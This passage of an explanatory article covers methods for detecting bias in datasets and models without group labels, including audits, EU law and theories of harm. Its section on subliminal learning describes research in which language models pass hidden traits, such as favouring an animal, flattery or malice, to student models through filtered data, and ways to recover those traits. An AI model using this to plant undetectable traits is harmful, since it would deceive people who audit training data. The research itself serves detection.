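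The researchers then generated portraits for 146 professions without mentioning gender or ethnicity, and counted how many fell into each region. The region associated with white men received 40.1% of the portraits. The researchers also divided the professions into five equal groups. For three of these groups, the table compares the share of portraits in regions associated with the word "woman" with the percentage of women among US workers.

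| Professions, by share of women | US workers (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (%) | Stable Diffusion 2 (%) | DALL·E 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Highest fifth | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

DALL·E 2 showed few women even in professions where about half of US workers are women. It also produced few portraits in regions associated with the word "Black". For the professions with the most Black workers, 4.5% of its portraits fell in these regions, while Black workers make up 22.1% of the workforce in those jobs.

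The comparison with real workers is approximate because a region associated with "woman" also contains portraits from other prompts, and its boundaries depend on how the generators depict women. If they produced long hair whenever a prompt specified a woman, a portrait of a short-haired female surgeon might fall into a region associated with men.

These three systems are now old. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight image generators and found that all but the oldest, Stable Diffusion 1.5, were fairly balanced by sex but still lacked racial diversity.

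*Stable Bias* doesn't use group labels for the portraits it measures, but the words in the prompts act as group labels for its reference set. Those words give its regions a meaning that the axis in the self-organising map lacks. An auditor of student grants can't generate students with a known background, so a similar reference set would have to come from real people.

### Guessing group membership

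A common alternative is to infer group membership from names and addresses. In the United States, analysts often combine the two with Bayes' rule. If r is a group, s a surname and a an area, then

$$P(r\mid s,a)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(a\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(a\mid r')}$$

If 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A, and 2% of group A but only 1% of everyone else live in a certain district, then someone with that surname in that district has a 75% chance of belonging to group A (0.6 × 0.02 / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.01)). This calculation assumes that surname and district are unrelated within each group.

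Random errors in such guesses make unequal treatment look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 28% of one and 18% of the other are rated high-risk. If the auditor mistakenly assigns 20% of each group to the other, the measured rates will be 26% and 20%, and the gap will shrink from 10 points to 6.

Errors in guessing group membership can distort the measured gap in either direction if they are related to the outcome. This would be a particular danger with DUO's score, which depends on where students live. If the guess also used the address, the students most likely to be counted as having a migration background might live closer to or farther from home than those the method missed, and so have different scores.

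Surnames would also miss some students. A student with a Dutch father and a Moroccan mother may have a Dutch surname but would still count under the statistics office's definition. Surnames would probably also identify students of Turkish or Moroccan origin better than those of Antillean origin, many of whom have European surnames. According to Computable, DUO's checks disproportionately affected all three groups.

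In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) warn that inferring race or gender from people's appearance in photographs can also entrench stereotypes, and can cause psychological harm when the guess is wrong.

### Asking people, or linking records

An alternative is FHIBE, a Sony AI dataset of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The participants reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and agreed to the use of their images for testing AI. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, which had a median of 12 times the local minimum wage.

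This avoids guessing but produces little data. Dividing the participants by age group, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of 9 images each. With 9 independent images, the standard error on an accuracy of 85% is about 12 percentage points, so FHIBE can't reliably compare most of these narrow groups. The team found the dataset difficult and expensive to make, according to Nature Asia.

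FHIBE is also a test set, which suits a face detector that anyone can run on new photographs. It can't be used to find out whom DUO sent inspectors to visit. For that, an auditor would need the students' own backgrounds. A voluntary survey could provide them, but students who had been investigated might be more likely to answer, or less willing to trust the agency that asked.

The Dutch audit used another method, which required neither guessing students' backgrounds nor asking about them. Statistics Netherlands held records of where people and their parents were born. It matched these with the grant data in a secure environment and released only totals, so neither DUO nor the auditors saw any individual student's background. This seems the best option for a public system in a country with such records. It isn't available for attributes that the state doesn't record, and many private companies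 would find it hard to arrange.

### What European law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. These include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. An organisation may therefore be free to compare its treatment of men and women but need a specific legal exception to do the same for ethnic groups.

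The EU's AI Act of 2024 created such an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the companies or agencies that develop them or have them developed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with a broader one, Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new article also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. The regulation's preamble gives risk-scoring tools for public permits and licences as an example of why the change was necessary.

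An organisation may process sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary to detect or correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. It must protect the data, prevent other parties from accessing them, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them. The ban on access by others could make independent audits harder.

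The organisation must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. So if it could find the bias with methods that work without group labels, it might not be allowed to use sensitive data. The Dutch case suggests that clustering alone would rarely be enough, since it did not identify the group. Anonymous totals from a statistics office might well be.

Article 4a permits the newly covered organisations to test for bias but does not require them to. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, data protection authorities supported the reform's aim but warned that it must not weaken the protection of personal data. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR itself was still going through the legislative process in July 2026.

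It is unclear whether Article 4a would have helped DUO. The exception applies to AI systems and models, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written by people. A formula with three inputs may fall outside that definition, even if it affects many students.

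## What can these methods not detect?

Some biases can't be detected with any amount of computing power. Suppose a dataset has two classes, and every picture in one shows a red circle while every picture in the other shows a blue square. Clustering would easily separate the classes. But someone collecting examples of different shapes could have produced the same pictures as someone collecting examples of different colours, so nobody can tell from the data whether colour or shape is the bias.

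A concept dictionary might not represent colour and shape as separate features. Let (1, 0) be the direction for red and (0, 1) the direction for circle, so that a red circle is (1, 1). To reconstruct it exactly, a sparse autoencoder with separate concepts for red and circle needs an activation of 1 for each. With λ = 1, the sparsity penalty is 2. A single unit-length "red circle" concept needs an activation of √2, so the penalty is about 1.4. If red things and circles always appear together, training favours the merged concept.

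### Separating factors without labels

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee a disentangled representation from unlabelled images alone. A representation is disentangled if a change in one factor behind an image, such as an object's size or brightness, changes only one number in the representation. The theorem assumes that each image comes from at least two independent factors and that the images could come from any generative process.

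The proof constructs a second set of factors that fits the images equally well. For example, suppose size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Define

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These mixtures are also independent and follow a standard bell curve. They determine size and brightness, so a program that starts from $u_1$ and $u_2$ can generate the same images with the same frequencies. A method that has only the images cannot tell which pair produced them. The theorem shows that such a substitute exists for any independent, continuous factors.

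Colour and shape in the opening example are perfectly correlated, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) shows that methods that look for independent factors fail when the true factors are correlated, because any model they learn that fits the data as well as the true one mixes those factors together. Very few labels were enough to separate the factors afterwards.

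Locatello's theorem leaves open whether real images have regularities that a well-chosen method could exploit. To look for signs of this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images with known factors. Settings and random starting numbers mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. The theorem doesn't rule out finding groups or measuring how often a pattern occurs, but an analyst can't assume that each direction in a representation matches one real feature.

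### Telling a cause from a coincidence

Task labels don't remove the ambiguity. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) studies data that come from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, with no record of which environment each item came from. It defines an invariant feature as one that directly causes the label. Such a feature's relation to the label stays the same across environments, but a spurious feature's relation to the label can change.

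In their example, an image has a shape and a colour, each of which usually matches the label:

| Features that match the label | Share of images (%) |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75 |
| Colour only | 21.25 |
| Shape only | 11.25 |
| Neither | 3.75 |

These figures could arise in two ways. In the first case, shape causes the label and matches it 75% of the time in both environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the second case, colour causes the label and matches it 85% of the time in both environments, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The pooled data are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from them which feature is stable without knowing which environment each example came from.

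Lin and colleagues proved that whenever the spurious features are related to the label, some other division into invariant and spurious features fits the pooled data equally well. They then built both histories with images of digits and tested four methods on new images in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. IRM searches for features whose relation to the label is stable across known environments. EIIL first infers the environments from an ordinary model's behaviour, and LfF gives extra weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased network.

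| Method | Environments known? | Accuracy when shape is the cause (%) | Accuracy when colour is the cause (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | no | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL treated shape as the real cause in both cases, although this was correct in only one and led to very poor results in the other. It could not distinguish the two cases because the pooled training data followed the same distribution in both.

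The theorem doesn't stop a method from discovering that both features predict the label. It also allows for extra information, such as the time or place at which somebody recorded each item. Let $H(Y\mid X)$ be the remaining uncertainty about the label once the feature is known, and let $\rho(Z)$ be a division of the data based on the extra information Z. Lin and colleagues showed that, under some further assumptions, their method finds the invariant features $X_v$ if two conditions hold:

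$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\ \text{ for every }\rho,\qquad H(Y\mid X_s)-H(Y\mid X_s,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\ \text{ for some }\rho$$

Z must meet two conditions. Once the invariant features are known, no division of the data based on Z may give further information about the label. For each spurious feature $X_s$, at least one division must show a change in that feature's relation to the label. Someone must know the data well enough to judge whether Z meets both conditions. The first condition fails if Z includes the labels.

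### Assumptions that break the tie

Methods that don't use bias labels still have to identify which feature is the bias, so each relies on an assumption about how biases behave.

#### The bias is easier to learn

*Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto, 2022) assumes that a network learns a bias before it learns the task. The method trains an ordinary classifier, clusters its representations with k-means and uses the clusters as bias labels for a second classifier. The paper calls this fully unsupervised, but the method needs task labels and an unbiased validation set, which would be hard to assemble without already knowing the bias.

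One test of the method used digits that usually appear on a particular background colour. When 99.9% of the training images had the usual colour, the second classifier recognised 53.9% of digits in an unbiased test, about the same as with the true colour labels (52.3%). When 99.5% had the usual colour, it recognised 74.4%, compared with 93.9% with the true colour labels and 72.1% with ordinary training. Colour predicted the digit less reliably in the second case, so the first classifier's clusters probably reflected digits as well as colours. Clustering after 10 passes through the data instead of 80 raised the result to 92.9%, but without the unbiased validation set an analyst would have no obvious way to choose when to stop.

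DeFund, the method in Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, makes a similar assumption but starts without task labels. It trains an encoder with SimCLR and adds a term to the loss:

$$\ell_{\text{reg}}=-\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}C_{ij}^2$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between the ith and jth numbers of the representation. Lowering this loss makes the numbers rise and fall together, so the representation can encode only a few patterns, and the researchers expect the spurious ones to remain. They then use task labels to train a linear classifier on this encoder, and treat the examples it misclassifies as exceptions to the bias.

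When the task was to recognise gender in photographs and the planted bias was age, DeFund found 75.9% of the exceptions, compared with 44.6% for ordinary SimCLR. When the task was to recognise race and the planted bias was gender, only 30% of the images DeFund flagged were exceptions. The researchers left out three standard test sets, including Waterbirds and the coloured digits, because SimCLR's representations were already insensitive to the planted features. An encoder that is insensitive to a feature can't be used to detect a bias towards it, even if a classifier trained from scratch on the same data would rely on that feature. The same problem could affect the method in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023), which uses a self-supervised model's predictions as a stand-in for the bias.

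A strong bias can also hide a weaker one. Park and colleagues used images of digits with two background colours. The colour on the left matched the digit 99% of the time, and the colour on the right 95%. LfF corrected for the left colour but made the model depend on the right one. The corrected model recognised 98.6% of digits when only the right colour matched and 4.7% when only the left one did. DeFund's approach gave more balanced results, but its model still recognised only 18.3% of digits when neither colour matched.

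#### The bias causes errors

Domino and FACTS look for biases among a classifier's errors, so they depend on the classifier misclassifying the exceptions to a bias. Park and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs in which 95% of the images in each class had the same kind of corruption. An ordinary network misclassified only 0.06% of the exceptions in the training images, because it had memorised the rest. Adding DeFund's loss term raised this to 51.4%.

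New images solve the memorisation problem only if they include exceptions. If they too contain only red circles and blue squares, a classifier that relies entirely on colour will make no mistakes.

#### The bias is irrelevant to the class name

ConceptScope uses CLIP to determine whether a concept belongs to the class name. This works for sand and turtles because CLIP learned from many other pictures of turtles. It would fail if CLIP had learned the same bias. For example, CLIP uses classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, so ConceptScope might count the classroom as part of the class "teacher".

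Class names can also mislead. In the version of the digit experiment where colour caused the label, a dataset maker might still have named the classes "zero" and "one". Under the rule, colour would then have wrongly counted as the bias and shape as the real cue.

#### People can recognise the bias

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) relies on people to decide which features are spurious. It takes a classifier trained with ImageNet's labels and selects the five features that contribute most to each of its 1,000 classes. People looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and judged 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs to be spurious. Whether a feature is spurious depends on the class. Flowers, for example, are essential to "daisy" but not to "monarch butterfly".

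Using this approach, Wang and colleagues found an unplanned bias in CelebA. Besides the familiar link between hair colour and gender, they found a feature that linked brown hair with brown skin. But people can only judge the features they are shown, so they would not have seen a bias in the sixth most important feature of a class.

### Features that training has removed

A linear probe can recover information that clusters miss, but only if the representation has kept it. SimCLR's colour distortions, for example, train the network to ignore colour differences that might matter later.

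*Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021) trained networks with colour distortions of different strengths. The stronger the distortion, the less information the representation contained about the image's original colours. Accuracy also fell on flowers and food, where colour is an important clue. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) argues that the usual distortions seriously damage the colour information in representations, and proposes varying colours only as real changes in lighting would. Training with these variations gave better results than the usual distortions on datasets where colour matters.

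Neither study measured skin tone. Information about it is plausibly lost too, since much of the difference between light and dark skin in a photograph is in brightness and hue. In the association tests described earlier, iGPT linked light skin with pleasant scenes and SimCLRv2 did not. But an untrained network made the same link as iGPT, so this is weak evidence about what SimCLRv2 had lost. A network could still encode skin tone indirectly, through features such as hair.

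Some researchers deliberately remove skin colour from representations. *CIRCLe* (Pakzad, 2022) describes a classifier for skin lesions that trains on diagnoses and skin types. A program recolours each image to look like a different skin type, and the loss penalises the classifier if the representation changes. This is meant to make diagnosis fairer, but it makes the representation a poor tool for an audit. If the diagnoses in the training data were less accurate for patients with dark skin, clustering these representations would be unlikely to group those patients together.

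Training can also preserve information about skin colour. *Automated Disentangling Analysis of Skin Colour for Lesion Images* (2026) describes a representation of skin colour that was learned from unlabelled dermatology images and lets users vary properties such as blood flow and the camera's white balance. The researchers still had to decide beforehand that skin colour was important.

### Biases without a contrast

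All these methods look for differences within the data or between collections. If a thermometer reads one degree too low for every patient, no cluster of patients will stand out. More readings from the same thermometer won't reveal the error, but a few from a more accurate one will.

The score that Jiang and colleagues use to find concepts that occur together shows why. If concept i appears in every document, then $p_i=1$ and $p_{ij}=p_j$, so for any less common concept j

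$$\text{NPMI}=\frac{\log\dfrac{p_j}{1\times p_j}}{-\log p_j}=0$$

A concept that appears everywhere is therefore unrelated to every other concept by this measure. If every reference letter in a collection commented on the applicant's appearance, the score would never reveal this. Lin and colleagues' second condition similarly requires spurious correlations to vary across the data. If a spurious feature has the same relation to the label however the data are divided, it looks the same as a real cause.

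These methods also can't detect a group that is missing from the data, because it can't form a cluster. If ImageNet contained no underwater leatherbacks, its turtle photographs would have no blue group, and testing a classifier on them couldn't show whether it fails on turtles at sea.

Labelling a small random sample can reveal that a group is missing or rare, but only if somebody thinks to check for that group. If none of 300 randomly chosen records belongs to it, the group probably makes up less than 1% of the dataset, because a group with a 1% share would be absent from such a sample only about 5% of the time.

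### When the recorded answers are biased

Slice discovery compares a classifier's predictions with recorded task labels, which may be unfair. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men have a disease, and doctors miss it in 30% of the women and 10% of the men. The records then label 700 women and 900 men as having the disease. A classifier that reproduces these labels perfectly is counted as making no errors, so Domino would find no slice, even though the classifier misses the disease in 300 women and 100 men.

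A more accurate classifier would appear less accurate when measured against these records. If it identified all 2,000 patients correctly, 300 of the women and 100 of the men would be counted as false alarms because their records are wrong. Slice discovery might then flag women as a group that the classifier diagnoses too often, and a developer who corrected this apparent error would train the classifier to repeat the doctors' mistakes.

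Clustering the patients without using the diagnoses might group the missed women together if their scans or test results resembled those of diagnosed patients. But the analyst would need independent diagnoses for at least a sample of patients to know what the cluster meant.

### Groups that are too small

Even with accurate labels, a badly served group may be too small to detect. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 20% of a group of 50 people and for 10% of the other 9,950 people in a dataset. If one cluster contains exactly this group, the test used earlier for clusters of errors gives

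$$z=\frac{0.20-0.10}{\sqrt{0.1005\,(1-0.1005)\left(\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{9950}\right)}}\approx 2.3$$

A difference this large in either direction would arise by chance about once in 50 tries. An analyst who divided the dataset into 200 clusters of 50 could therefore expect about four such differences even if the classifier treated everyone equally. A Bonferroni correction for 200 tests would raise the z-score required for significance to about 3.7.

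In practice, the group will probably share a cluster with other people. If the cluster also contains 450 unaffected people, its error rate is only 11%, and z falls to 0.7. The extra people make the gap ten times smaller but the standard error only about three times smaller. The Dutch audit tried minimum cluster sizes of 5,000 students and more, so a group of a few hundred could have appeared only as a small part of a larger cluster.

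Ten times as much data, with the group's share unchanged, would raise z to about 7.4 for the isolated group and 2.3 for the diluted one. For a small group, finding the right boundary raises z about as much as collecting ten times the data.

### Traits with no visible trace

Training data can also pass on a trait unrelated to its visible content. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to favour an animal, such as the owl, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student named the teacher's favourite animal more often than a student trained on an ordinary model's numbers did.

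van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and extended it to politicians. In one experiment with the model Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary student named Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78%. The results varied a good deal. Students sometimes became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

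The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Its AUROC was 0.53, where guessing would give 0.50. Clustering the lists by their content would probably do no better.

#### How the trait gets through

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal representation. If h is the representation of a prompt x, the direction is the average change that the teacher's instruction causes:

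$$v=\underset{x}{\text{mean}}\,\big[h(\text{instruction to love owls},x)-h(\text{neutral instruction},x)\big]$$

Removing this direction while the teacher generated its numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer. Adding it to a model with no such instruction made that model's numbers transmit the trait. The students learned a direction close to v because moving that way helped them predict the teacher's numbers.

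This explains why the trait usually passes only between copies of the same model. The direction affects a model's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model, and another model represents owls differently. The explanation also helps predict which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on Qwen. For four of them, adding the direction never made the model favour the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work found that the transfer depends on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

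Training details matter too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a cheap form of training that leaves a model's weights $W_0$ alone and adds a correction:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and α scales it. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on giving the student the same standing instruction in training and testing. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the matching instruction and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

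That paper's title is an overstatement, though. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) trained only the vectors that represent input tokens, without LoRA. This strengthened the transfer and produced it in Llama models that had shown almost none.

#### Recovering the trait

Hu and colleagues also showed that the trait leaves a trace that the right method can find. Their method, SALVE, searches for the instruction s that makes the teacher's answers y to the prompts x most predictable:

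$$\min_s\ \text{mean}\,\big[-\log p(y\mid x,s)\big]$$

SALVE first adjusts vectors that take the place of a written instruction, then has the model put those vectors into words and keeps the wordings that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs on lists of numbers, the recovered instruction named the teacher's favourite animal. SALVE also worked on lists that had failed to pass the trait to a student. The simple classifier had only the numbers as input, whereas SALVE can compare them with what the model would ordinarily have written.

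SALVE also recovered hidden traits from real preference data that the researchers had filtered to encourage flattery or malice. On this data, it worked even with models unrelated to the one used for filtering. The recovered instructions can contain invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates. All the main tests used data that Hu and colleagues had built to carry a trait, usually one that a single instruction could describe. An accidental bias might be harder to recover, because there may be no single instruction that describes it.

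## When is a discovered pattern a harm, and when only a regularity?

In ConceptScope, Choi and Lim used one rule to link ice rinks with New York City and bridegrooms with East Asian settings. The rule flags contexts that are unusually strong for their class. The first link might make a classifier slightly worse at recognising rinks in other cities. The second could affect whose wedding photographs a search program finds, and it concerns how a widely used dataset portrays a culture. The rule can't be used to distinguish between these consequences because it uses only the strength of each context.

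Choi and Lim consider it an advantage that their program identifies biases automatically, whereas users of some earlier methods had to specify, for example, that sand is a bias for sea turtles. This saves work, but "bias" then means only that a context appears with a class unusually often. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the program linked cats with indoor rooms, dogs with couches and birds with bird feeders, which hardly anyone would call harmful.

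### Why statistics alone can't answer the question

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) write in the introduction to *Fairness and Machine Learning* that some patterns in data are knowledge that people want, such as the link between smoking and cancer, while others are stereotypes that they might not want a model to learn, such as the link between girls and pink. A learning algorithm has no general way to tell the two kinds of pattern apart, because the difference comes from social norms and moral judgements.

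They make the same point about a decision, Amazon's choice of where to offer free same-day delivery. In 2016, journalists found that White residents of many US cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to have access to the service. Amazon replied that it had chosen the neighbourhoods for efficiency and cost, and that race was not an explicit factor. Barocas and colleagues point out that there would have been no similar outcry if the company had favoured ZIP codes ending in an odd digit. The gap could have been just as large, but there is no history of segregation between odd and even ZIP codes.

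A statistical criterion for harm takes only a distribution as input, so it must give the same result for identical distributions. If two situations have the same distribution and only one is harmful, the criterion misclassifies one of them, and a better algorithm would not solve this problem.

Suppose a tool predicts who will commit another crime, with these results for two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
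|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People flagged as high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged people who will reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged people who won't reoffend | 100 | 40 |

When the tool flags someone as likely to reoffend, it is correct 75% of the time in both groups. But among people who won't reoffend, it flags 20% in group A (100 of 500) and 5% in group B (40 of 800). The tool is therefore fair if fairness means that flags are equally accurate in both groups, but not if it means that people who won't reoffend are equally likely to be flagged.

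People disagreed in the same way about COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the news site ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Yet Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect tool can give scores the same meaning in both groups and also equalise their rates of false positives and false negatives.

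Even if everyone agreed on one measure, its moral meaning would depend on how people used the tool. If judges jail everyone who is flagged, the higher rate of false alarms seems unfair to group A. If a city instead uses the flags to offer people useful services, the false alarms bring members of group A extra help, even though every number in the table is the same. The encyclopedia attributes this argument to Mayson and to Grant.

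How a system reaches its decisions can also matter. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) repeats a warning from earlier work that fair and unfair procedures can look identical to someone who compares only their outputs with the true outcomes. For example, one lender might reject people for having low incomes and another for living in a certain district. If everyone in the district has a low income and nobody else does, the two lenders will make the same decisions.

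One could add variables to the data for the use, the procedure and the history of each group. A program could then classify a pattern differently depending on whether it is used to decide on prison or on services, but only after someone had specified which uses are harmful. Statistics can still be good evidence. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman treats a difference between groups in the balance of errors as a sign of possible unfairness and a reason to look further, though not as unfairness in itself.

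### Gender in every part of a photograph

These judgements might be unnecessary if every pattern connected with a protected group could be removed. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested whether this is feasible for gender in COCO and in OpenImages, another large photograph collection. They define a gender artefact as a visual cue that correlates with gender and that a modern classifier can learn and people can interpret.

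The researchers trained classifiers to predict whether the person in a photograph was labelled "male" or "female", while hiding different parts of the image. This required group labels, which recorded how other people perceived each person's gender. They used the classifiers only to study the datasets and oppose automatic gender recognition in practice.

The table gives the AUROC on COCO, as a percentage. A classifier that could not distinguish the labels would score 50.

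| What the classifier received | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4 |
| The person, with the background hidden | 92.7 |
| The background, with the person's shape blanked out | 79.6 |
| A list of the objects present | 75.4 |
| The person's silhouette | 74.8 |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| The person's pose, at a standard size and position | 58.0 |
| The average red, green and blue of the photograph | 58.0 |
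| The position of the person's centre | 51.5 |

The average colour helps predict gender because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up and tend to have lighter skin. Men also tend to appear smaller and in motion, and women larger and standing still. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the objects that best predicted "male", and hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears among those that best predicted "female". Even a list of ten randomly chosen object types gave an AUROC of 58.0%.

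Some of these cues are weak. Predicting gender from the average colour gives an AUROC of 58%, which means it would put a random pair of photographs, one of each gender, in the wrong order 42% of the time. But there are many such cues, and removing one leaves the others. Blanking out the person, as several methods for reducing bias do, still leaves an AUROC of about 71% to 80%.

Meister and colleagues also examined a method that learns which pixels to remove to hide gender. They report that 76.8% of the removed pixels came from the background, and take this as evidence that the method mostly removes the scene. But people cover only about 13% to 18% of a COCO photograph on average. If a person covers 15%, removing pixels at random would take 85% from the background, so the method removed pixels from people somewhat more often than chance would. It still erased about a fifth of the background,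 including things that an object detector might need.

Meister and colleagues conclude that removing all the gender artefacts is infeasible. An unlabelled search of COCO might return clusters of skateboarders, close-up portraits and people on grass, all of which would correlate with gender. If that correlation alone made a pattern a bias, almost any cluster of people could count as one. Meister and colleagues also say that the artefacts are not necessarily harmful, and that a model trained for another task may not learn them.

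### Bias as departure from a norm

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind. This definition covers both harmless and harmful cases, and the same thing can be biased by one standard but not by another.

Danks and London give the example that, in the United States, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures differ from women's share of the general population, so both are statistical biases. Whether either is a moral bias depends on why the gap exists and on what the distribution of jobs ought to be. They add that the gap in aerospace engineering may be better evidence of discrimination than the gap in speech and language pathology, because US workplaces have a history of discriminating against women but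 not against men.

Statistical and moral standards can also conflict. Suppose a health service whose records reflect an unjust status quo trains a model to allocate care. Danks and London suggest that the developers might deliberately train on data that reflect the distribution they want, which would make the model statistically biased in order to avoid moral bias.

Fazelpour and Danks (2021) develop the definition in *Algorithmic bias* with the example of a university that predicts which students will succeed. If the university measures success by first-year grades, and minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, its predictions for these students will be lower than if it had used second-year grades. The same code could then harm minority students if the university uses it for admissions, but benefit them if the university uses it to offer support. The code could also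 be unbiased at one university and biased at another.

Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, examines the claim that algorithms themselves cannot be biased, and argues that statistical bias can result in morally important bias. For example, skewed records may lead a hospital to treat some patients worse, even if nobody is at fault for the skew.

The definition is useful mainly because it requires people to state their norm. ConceptScope's norm, for example, is the average strength of the other contexts in the same class. Someone else might prefer that each region appear in proportion to its population. East Asia has about a fifth of the world's people, so a dataset that shows a fifth of its bridegrooms in East Asian settings would meet that norm. ConceptScope could still flag the setting if the other four-fifths were spread over many weaker contexts.

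The definition doesn't specify which norm to use, and every dataset departs from some norm. Fazelpour and Danks expect reasonable people to disagree about the choice. For example, members of a university may differ over whether to value high graduation rates, help for the students least likely to succeed, or the repair of past injustice. Fazelpour and Danks note that in politics, people with different values can sometimes support the same policy, but different values almost always lead to different algorithms.

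### Who loses what

A more direct approach is to check whether anyone is worse off. Researchers commonly distinguish two kinds of harm. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds something of value, such as a loan or a job, or imposes a burden, such as an investigation. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out.

Amazon's delivery areas are a possible allocative harm, and stereotyping in machine translation is a representational one. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program that translates a Turkish sentence about a doctor into English has to use one or the other. Barocas and colleagues report that the share of women in an occupation and the habit of writing "he" when the gender is unknown together almost perfectly predicted which pronoun translation programs used for dozens of occupations. The translations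 were stereotyped even though they reflected real statistics and a writing convention.

Some cases combine the two kinds of harm. The encyclopedia describes a study by Latanya Sweeney in which searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely to return a result about an arrest record than searches for white-sounding names. Such results demean the people they concern, and an employer who saw them might reject an applicant because of them. Scholars disagree about whether the stereotype is wrong in itself or only because of effects like this.

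This approach explains why a pattern in a dataset is often not yet a harm. The correlation between men and grass in COCO harms nobody until someone builds a system that relies on it or shows the photographs in a way that demeans people. Researchers should therefore start with a system's decisions when looking for allocative harm, and with what people see when looking for representational harm.

Comparing groups can also miss a harm. Fazelpour and Danks point out that an algorithm can leave everyone worse off. No group would then be at a disadvantage compared with another.

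### Does the pattern change a decision?

A causal test asks whether a decision would change if the pattern did. If x is the suspect feature and ŷ the decision, the effect of x is

$$\text{effect}=P(\hat y=1\mid do(x=1))-P(\hat y=1\mid do(x=0))$$

The term $do(x=1)$ means setting the feature to 1, rather than selecting cases where it is already 1. The skin-lesion experiment did this by inserting a coloured patch, which often changed the prediction from malignant to benign. A patch, like sand, is morally neutral, but this effect is dangerous because a doctor might miss a cancer.

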